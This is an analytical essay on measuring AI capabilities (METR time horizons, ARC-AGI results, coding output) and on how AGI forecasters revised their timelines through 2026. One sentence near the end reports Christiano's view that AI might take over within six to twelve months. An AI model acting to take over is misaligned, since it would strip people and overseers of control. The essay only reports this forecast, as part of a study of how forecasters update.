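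*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gives an example of an ability that the general factor had hidden. The researchers first confirmed that scores on ten ordinary benchmarks share a single factor in a sample of 156 models. They then gave ten recent models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The researchers supplied a full record of earlier moves, so the models didn't have to memorise anything.

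Several models scored close to zero on the hardest version that used pictures alone. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that repeated information already in the picture. People did about equally well with pictures and with text. Only eleven people were tested, and newer models may read pictures better, but a forecaster who relied on the general factor would not have expected such a gap.

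Correlations also describe how models compare with one another, and the best model at a task can still be bad at it. If every model's score on a new test were a hundredth of its score on an old one, the two tests would correlate perfectly, but even the best model would fail the new one. To find out how far one domain lags behind another, and whether the gap is closing, researchers need to measure the level and growth rate of performance in each domain on a common scale.

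### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared AI progress across domains. METR had already found that the time horizon on software and research tasks, at a 50% success rate, had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and perhaps every four months in 2024. It then estimated how long people take to complete the tasks in nine existing benchmarks from several domains, and used published scores to calculate each model's horizon.

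Science questions, contest mathematics and programming gave similar results to METR's own tasks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was the exception, with a horizon that doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

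A domain's growth rate matters more than how far it currently lags. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter than the leaders' is 5.6 doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, it would reach their present level in just under two years, but at Tesla's rate it would take more than nine.

AI did catch up with people at computer use within a year on at least one test, OSWorld, which consists of small jobs such as changing a setting or editing a document. According to Epoch AI, people take a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeed at roughly 73% of them, while the best systems at the time of its article managed a little over 40%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 72.6%, according to the results that Epoch AI compared with AI Digest's survey.

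The improvement in computer use is better evidence for broad progress than another high score in mathematics would have been. But it doesn't distinguish the deep explanation from the contingent one, because developers were working on computer use directly. Part of the original weakness was also due to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR cites an analysis by OSWorld's makers in which these occurred in over 75% of the failures examined, so the models' plans may often have been good enough already.

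METR cautioned that its comparison may not extend to other domains. Like TsviBT, it pointed out that tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on, and it added that people may prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. The nine benchmarks barely test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also had almost no domains with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

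Self-driving had the slowest progress of the domains METR compared, and it was the only one measured by real-world performance. This fits the common view that AI progresses more slowly with physical machines, but it is weak evidence about robotics. The figures come from drivers who report how far they travel before having to take over, and they may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR also thought Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of the system it measured. Forecasters can set most of this evidence aside if their definition of AGI includes only cognitive work, but not if it requires a robot to assemble a model car, as the stricter Metaculus question does.

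### The ARC-AGI tests

If developers can raise a score by training on similar tasks, a good way to look for general ability is to test systems on tasks the developers can't prepare for. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, and most people find the puzzles manageable. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as a measure of how well a system generalises from a few examples to new tasks.

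The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. In May, Chollet and his colleagues reported in their paper *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%. The best of the 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%, and in December OpenAI reported a score of 52.9% for GPT-5.2, according to IntuitionLabs. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *GPT-5.6 Series* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

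Models went from 3.0% to 92.5% in fourteen months on a test meant to resist specialised skill. Either they became much better at working out unfamiliar rules, or developers found a way to train for this type of puzzle (for example, by generating many similar ones), or both. A later test with a new format helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations.

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the grids with short turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to experiment, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The models would detect that an action had changed something but fail to infer the rule behind it, or mistake the game for a different, familiar one. Sometimes they completed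 a level without learning how the game worked.

Both models were among the best available, so a prediction of their scores based on their general standing would have been badly wrong. The common factor did not predict performance on this task when models were first tested on it.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September, four months after that analysis, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores in two set-ups. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these keep its hidden reasoning available from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost.

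| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

People widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol got its score in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. Changing the model added about 55 points and changing Astra's harness added another 37, so most of the gap would remain without the second harness.

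Whether the second set-up is fair depends on what someone wants to know. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the Standard harness had understated Sol's ability by discarding its reasoning between moves. Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings any customer can use are acceptable but software built for the benchmark is not. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. A forecaster should use the Standard score to compare one year's models with the next, but the higher score is more informative about what a customer could get an AI system to do in September 2026.

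ARC Prize, which knows these tests best, also misjudged which difference between humans and machines would last. Before the launch, it expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. But at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The series supports both sides to some extent. In the spring, very capable models failed at a kind of task they had not met before, as we would expect under the contingent explanation. By the autumn, the failure had mostly gone. If OpenAI trained Astra on many games of this type, the result mainly shows how fast a developer can add a domain once a test for it exists. If it didn't, the result is strong evidence of a more general ability. Either way, it would have been a mistake to treat the spring scores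 as a sign of a lasting barrier.

Other domains may not progress the same way. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but did not claim it was AGI, and noted that the games, with their fixed rules and definite goals, don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### A forecast that relied on ARC-AGI-2

In April 2025, a post on an online forum predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030. Its first reason was that tests such as ARC-AGI-2, which are easy for people, exposed the weaknesses of the best models. The post listed several GPT models that had scored zero.

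In the discussion that followed, the writer said that a high score on the test would show an incremental step towards AGI, while a low score that lasted for several more years would show slow progress or none. The writer added that even a score of 100% would not prove that a system was AGI, and hoped that AI would solve the test in the next few years rather than in ten.

By this standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% should make the writer give up the first reason and raise the probability of AGI by 2030. If years of low scores would have lowered that probability, a high score after fifteen months has to raise it. Suppose the writer had given AGI by 2030 a 2% chance and thought such a score by mid-2026 was four times as likely if AGI was coming by 2030 as if it wasn't. The odds would rise from 2:98 to 8:98, a probability of about 7.5%. The prediction would still probably be right. Several of the post's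 other reasons, such as AI's small effect on productivity and slow progress in robotics, don't depend on ARC-AGI-2.

The writer had said that no other test of general intelligence seemed as carefully designed as this one. If they now reply that it measured a narrow skill after all, as AlphaGo's rating did, they should be less confident that they can recognise a test of general intelligence, including the next one they cite.

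Readers of the post had raised a better objection at the time. Benchmark makers choose tasks that current models fail, because a test that models already pass isn't much use. A score near zero at launch is therefore almost guaranteed, and is little evidence of how general the weakness is. One reader added that scores on many benchmarks had stayed near zero and then risen quickly, and thought the same might happen here within a generation or two of models. The objection applies equally to ARC-AGI-3's scores in the spring of 2026.

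### Learning on the job

Some people expect AGI to be distant because of how AI systems learn, rather than which tasks they can do. Bouchard (2025), in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, and that a large stock of slowly learned skills is no substitute. His main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the strategy game's top league. Even a person who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Human opponents who met AlphaStar repeatedly may also have learned to beat it, while AlphaStar stayed the same.

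Part of his case is now out of date. He asked why no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, and OpenAI has since credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also weaken his case, because it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed.

Those results don't refute the rest of his argument. ARC-AGI-3 games are short and don't change in response to the player, whereas StarCraft opponents and most jobs do change in response to what a person does. An employee spends months learning how a company works, which colleagues to ask and what went wrong last time, and a model that learns a game from its notes has not shown that it can do this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar point about its own measure.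 An eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the job could do in a day.

Work that depends on judgement is also hard to score. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour on legal judgement is praise from a manager at Harvey, a company that sells AI for legal work, quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He said that Astra noticed unsupported assumptions as a careful lawyer would. He may be right, but a customer's impression of early tests is much weaker evidence than a benchmark score. Zhu leaves open whether even benchmarks that imitate paid work predict how well models do the actual work.

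### More code than finished software

Programming is the best field for comparing benchmarks with real work, because AI is very good at it and developers leave public records of what they produce. Programming benchmarks have also moved closer to whole projects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, in which a model works alone for weeks to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines, and by July the best model scored 56%. But rebuilding an existing program doesn't require deciding what it should do or whether anyone wants it.

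Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied people using AI on their own projects. MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) that they found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Both figures could be right even if the extra code is good. Suppose AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast but doesn't change the speed of other work on a project. If writing code took 36% of the time, and deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and agreeing on changes with other people took the rest, the whole project would go only 1.3 times as fast. The true shares are unknown, and some of the extra activity may be code that developers later throw away.

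This matters for AGI timelines because AGI has to do the other 64% too. Hanson wanted to measure average progress across tasks as varied as those in the economy, and finished releases come closer to that than lines of code do. Shortening a timeline in proportion to the growth in coding activity would therefore have gone too far. But treating the 30% as the true rate of AI progress would be the opposite mistake, since a bottleneck can hold output down for years and then disappear quickly once AI can do the remaining steps.

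The flat downloads are harder to interpret. The additional software might be poor or unnecessary, but people also have limited time to try new programs, so total downloads might stay flat even if every new release were excellent. A better check would be to follow teams that also have AI do the testing and review. If growth in their releases begins to catch up with growth in their code, the delay came from steps that AI had not yet taken over. If it doesn't, the harder part is probably deciding what is worth building.

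## How forecasters have revised their AGI timelines since 2022

A forecaster who sees AI improve at many kinds of work has a reason to revise her AGI date, but the evidence doesn't determine by how much. Many people and groups have published more than one date since 2022, so we can examine how they responded to each surprise and whether their reasons are sound.

### Surveys, crowds and panels

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about two versions of AGI in 2022 and again in October 2023. The year by which they gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. For machines that can take over every occupation, it moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

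Grace's 2016 survey had also produced a date of about 2060, so researchers' forecasts stayed about the same for six years, even though GPT-3 appeared in that time. The date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Researchers may have paid little attention to language models until they could use one. But AI Impacts surveyed a new and much larger sample of 2,778 people in 2023, so part of the change may come from who answered.

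AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, highlights that the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in the month the results were published, although mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Because the responses were 21 months old at publication, they don't show how researchers reacted to anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

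Forecasters on Metaculus can update their predictions within days. On the stricter of the site's two AGI questions, which requires a robot to assemble a model car, their median forecast was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later, according to 80,000 Hours. By July 2026 it was October 2032. These dates were 6.5, 7.8 and 6.2 years away when forecast, so in July 2026 the forecasters thought AGI was about as far off as they had a year and a half earlier.

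Twelve of the 28 months of delay in 2025 could have occurred without any bad news. If a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in each coming year, provided it hasn't arrived already, her median stays the same number of years away, so her date moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI.

Even the full 28 months is much less than the gap of just over four years between the crowd's dates for Metaculus's two questions.

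The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in April and May 2026, under a more demanding definition of AGI. The definition requires a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

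These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that included, the experts reach even odds only when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. They put the 75% point at 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts even odds at about 2057.

The question the institute repeated from its first survey was about AI's impact by 2040, although the title of these results describes experts updating their timelines. Panellists rated the impact on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one point. The same people answered the same question, so this is good evidence of a real but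 small change in belief.

The panel may still have moved too little. The median expert forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which implied a doubling about every seven months, but expected it to reach eight hours only by 2030. That increase is one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would take over three years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or doubted that METR would have tasks long enough to measure an eight-hour horizon. Forecasts can also be inconsistent when people answer each question separately.

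### Why dates moved later in 2025 while scores rose

Late in 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, and many people moved their AGI dates earlier. In the second half of 2025 they moved those dates later again, although benchmark scores kept rising. 80,000 Hours tried to explain this in a podcast episode in January 2026.

Developers had trained the reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. People hoped the training would also help with messier work, but it didn't help much. The models became far better at mathematics and still couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee of an AI company told the presenter that he now expected AGI later than before, because this result ruled out one route to very fast progress.

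More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement also seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Developers could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give models ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions. Scaling up the training looked likely to take a lot of computation too. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed, might use computation only a millionth as efficiently as training on existing text.

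In each case people had learned why the scores had risen. If a gain comes from a source that will soon run out, forecasts for later years can fall even though this year's score was higher than expected.

The presenter was not very confident in this explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when gains from an older method slowed. Within weeks, the mood reversed. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in early February, programmers reported that their work was changing completely, and forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier.

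In a note added that month, 80,000 Hours warned that the change in mood was probably larger than the change in AI. Models might have become good enough to be worth using at work, in which case adoption would jump even if progress was steady. The note also weakened two parts of the January explanation. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, so thinking time that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. Reinforcement learning had also enabled models to finish tasks that older ones failed however much thinking time they had.

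Individual forecasters followed much the same path. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 forecasts, most of them from named researchers who had published at least two. From 2023 to early 2025, most forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025 only Todd did, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei moved theirs later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The chart combines forecasts that use fairly different definitions of AGI, so the direction of each person's change is more reliable than a comparison of their dates.

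### Greenblatt after GPT-5

In 2025, when AI progressed faster than usual, Ryan Greenblatt moved his AGI timeline later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains his reasons and gives his probabilities that AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development. At the start of 2025, he put the probability at 25% by the start of 2029 and about 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5 came out in August, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

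METR's 50% time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt had earlier thought progress might be much faster still, with the horizon reaching eight hours by the time he wrote. But companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, and no very large jump followed.

He also worked backwards from 2029:

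1. AI would first have to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. To get there by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days. He expected 170 days, which would put month-long tasks about four years away, and gave the faster pace roughly a 25% chance.
2. Going from month-long benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering would probably take well over a year.
3. Automating the rest of AI research would take perhaps another three to 18 months, even with AI speeding up the work.

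He lowered his probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15%, which multiplies the odds by about 0.53. This implies a likelihood ratio of the same size, so he treated the results of 2025 as roughly half as likely if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't. For 2033, the ratio is 0.82. He moved ten percentage points out of the years before 2029, putting five in the next four years and five in later ones. This makes sense for someone who has become more doubtful about one very fast route.

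He acknowledged that a year of progress at or above the trend makes it less likely that AI is about to stall, which could have raised his figure for 2033, but he thought the absence of a big jump mattered more. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That would make GPT-5 weaker evidence, though much of his case rested on the whole year's models.

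### How the AI Futures Project refits its model

Kokotajlo and Lifland, both at the AI Futures Project, have been predicting dates for AGI since before ChatGPT was released. In the table, AGI means AI that can match the best human experts at almost all cognitive work, though some early figures are based on looser definitions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
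| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his AGI date about four years later during 2025, in large part because of his own models. In July he added two years after correcting the model behind *AI 2027* and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In November he added two more because of early results from a replacement model. 80,000 Hours describes one of the project's corrections, which was to allow for improvements becoming harder to find as research advances. Kokotajlo and Lifland should have made that change even if AI had progressed as they expected.

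The replacement model, which they published in December 2025, first forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The model measures progress by METR's time horizon, so it needs the horizon's current doubling time and a guess at how long the horizon must be for an Automated Coder.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024 and METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

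A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. It starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Time until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 5.5 years |
| 4 months | 3 years | 4.0 years |
| 4 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |

The full model gives earlier dates because it lets the doublings speed up. In this simpler version, the doubling time accounts for three-quarters of the change. That is reassuring because METR's data support a shorter doubling time, while nobody can measure how long the horizon needs to be.

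In August, AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one from AI companies' revenue and the other from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

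Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which implies 4.25 doublings over 21 months and a date of May 2028. But estimates of current uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a current uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and 4 gives September 2027.

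The three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged they might have favoured their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift figures.

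### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later they revised their timelines again, by much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this effect is much bigger than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

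Their new forecasts were mainly for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

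The forecasters reached these dates partly by filtering runs of the old model, which simulates many futures with different values for its uncertain inputs. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth from a higher starting point. Simpler extrapolations of Anthropic's own data, including the share of research tasks that AI handles, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

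Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Filtering therefore relies on a small and unusual group of runs from a model that has just failed badly. The forecasters looked into why it had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

Filtering on 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as exact, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the overall acceleration was 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2. Someone who had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance started with odds of 1 to 24. To reach even odds, she would have to think METR's estimate was 24 times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one. If she thought it was only six times as likely, she would reach 20%.

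METR's staff may have seen enough inside Anthropic to justify a ratio of 24. The extrapolations add support because most don't depend on the 1.7. But the February date in particular looks too early, and the forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the revisions went in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reported that Christiano, who in 2021 had given transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, now thought AI might take over within six to twelve months.

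Mowshowitz also complained that many people were only now making changes they should have made months before. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how much AI was speeding up their work, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. His complaint is partly fair. Outsiders had good reason to discount companies' claims about themselves, so independent confirmation was new evidence. But anyone who thought METR would probably confirm the claims should have made most of the change before the report came out.

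### Changes of question that look like changes of mind

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had delayed its forecast. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* said the date when AI would learn to write code autonomously had moved back about three years, from 2027 to the 2030s. AI Futures Project published a correction that month. The scenario's 2027 was the forecasters' *most likely* single year, while the later dates on the website came from running the new model with Lifland's middle value for every input.

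A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be far from their median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, a 10% chance in each of the next three years, and smaller chances spread over the following decades. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is after 2030. A journalist who compares that most likely year with a median reported later will describe a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to about 2030, but the newspapers couldn't show that by comparing his most likely year with a median.

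In their August 2026 update, the AI Futures forecasters also changed the question by making all their dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it down. They had not been clear about this before, and some of them had assumed it while their published documents implied the opposite. A forecaster who expects regulation to cause delays will give an earlier date under the new rule, even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

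A similar problem affects the project's comparison of real progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. The forecasters estimated in April that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August at 70–90%, but between the two estimates they dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the calculation. The measures being averaged also vary widely. The AI blog Second Thoughts noted that in the 65% estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to software research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while benchmark scores and datacentre construction raised the average. Kokotajlo uses the comparison to check his dates. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

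### Revisions that people see coming

Carlsmith argues in a 2023 essay that if you can foresee changing your mind, you should change it now. If someone expects next year's models to make AGI feel close, but waits until she has tried them before she updates, then for a year she holds a probability she expects to abandon.

OpenAI's Astra probably hadn't affected the AI Futures forecasts, according to a reply to a reader's question in August, because the forecasting model already assumes that companies will release something more powerful every few months. This reasoning is right, since a release that was already expected shouldn't change a forecast.

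Other forecasters seem to have put off revisions they could foresee. FutureSearch's author noted that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, but admitted that he had a fair idea of the direction of his. Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030, possibly sooner, in May. If he expects to keep shortening his estimate, he should consider why he hasn't already shortened it further.

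Hassabis might have a good answer if he also sees a small chance of a large move later, for example because a method stops working. It's also unclear how much his timeline has actually changed. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets report different figures for his earlier timeline, and he has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take AGI seriously.

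In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. He now says that AI stayed on the faster trend and that his forecasts were too slow. He had also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. Where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb faster than expected. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. The compromise was sensible while he had only a few months of data, but he should have given the slower trend less weight with each further month of fast progress.

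None of these series is long enough for a convincing statistical test. Lifland made five revisions in a row towards earlier dates from 2021 to April 2025, then two towards later dates, then two large ones towards earlier dates in April and November 2026. Someone who reacts too slowly would tend to produce long runs in one direction, but shuffling those nine revisions at random would produce equally few changes of direction about a quarter of the time. Measuring the movement of a probability, as Augenblick and Rabin do, doesn't help either, because Greenblatt's drop from 25% to 15% is about a nineteenth of the total movement we would expect from a starting probability of 25% by the time the question resolves.

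A large group of forecasters provides less independent evidence than it seems to, because they read the same news and each other's work. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, and he chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly because Greenblatt and Lifland favoured one. When everyone on FutureSearch's chart shifts to earlier dates in the same three months, those shifts may amount to two or three independent judgements.

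Forecasters' estimates also change without new evidence. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), someone who appears to be Greenblatt placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, he decided that he was close to Lifland, whose median for the Automated Coder was two years later than Kokotajlo's, and said his views weren't very stable. If reflection alone can move a forecast by several months, a revision of that size after a new model's release may have little to do with the model.

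### Making a revision checkable

Greenblatt's revision is easy to examine because he gave probabilities for the same event by the same two dates both before and after revising. If he had only said that his timelines were "somewhat longer", readers couldn't have worked out how much weight he gave the evidence, or seen that he had changed his probability more for 2029 than for 2033.

A forecaster who changes her model and her data at the same time should report the two effects separately. She can run the old model on the new data, record the resulting date, and only then change the model. The April 2026 update lists several changes to the inputs but gives only one combined shift for each forecaster, so a reader can't tell how much of Kokotajlo's shift came from METR's measurements and how much from his impression of Opus 4.6. Rerunning the model with one change at a time would show how much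 each contributed.

Forecasters should also say beforehand which results would change their forecasts. Publishing a model does some of this automatically. The AI Futures forecasters put their model online in August, so in November they could show that it had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7, and they couldn't claim to have expected one.

Forecasters can also use a model to tell readers how much future results are likely to change its forecast. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked whether big changes in the forecast would be foreseeable well in advance or could happen suddenly. November's revision showed that a single report could cause a big, sudden change. AI Futures Project told another reader that a further year of data should on average reduce the forecasters' uncertainty, but might increase it if AGI came to seem further away, because the probability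 would then be spread over more years. The forecasters could publish numbers for these expectations by simulating next year's data and recording how much the forecast changes in each case.

METR could repeat its estimate in the spring of 2027, which would test the November forecast before the end of the year. If AI's contribution has grown well beyond 1.7 by then, AI research is accelerating itself roughly as the filtered model predicts. If it is still about 1.7, progress is fast but no longer accelerating, and dates based on further acceleration should move later. Kokotajlo and Lifland could say now how many months they would add in that case. They would also need to define a deliberate slowdown, since their forecast assumes there won't be one. If people disagreed about whether a pause was deliberate, nobody could score the forecast.
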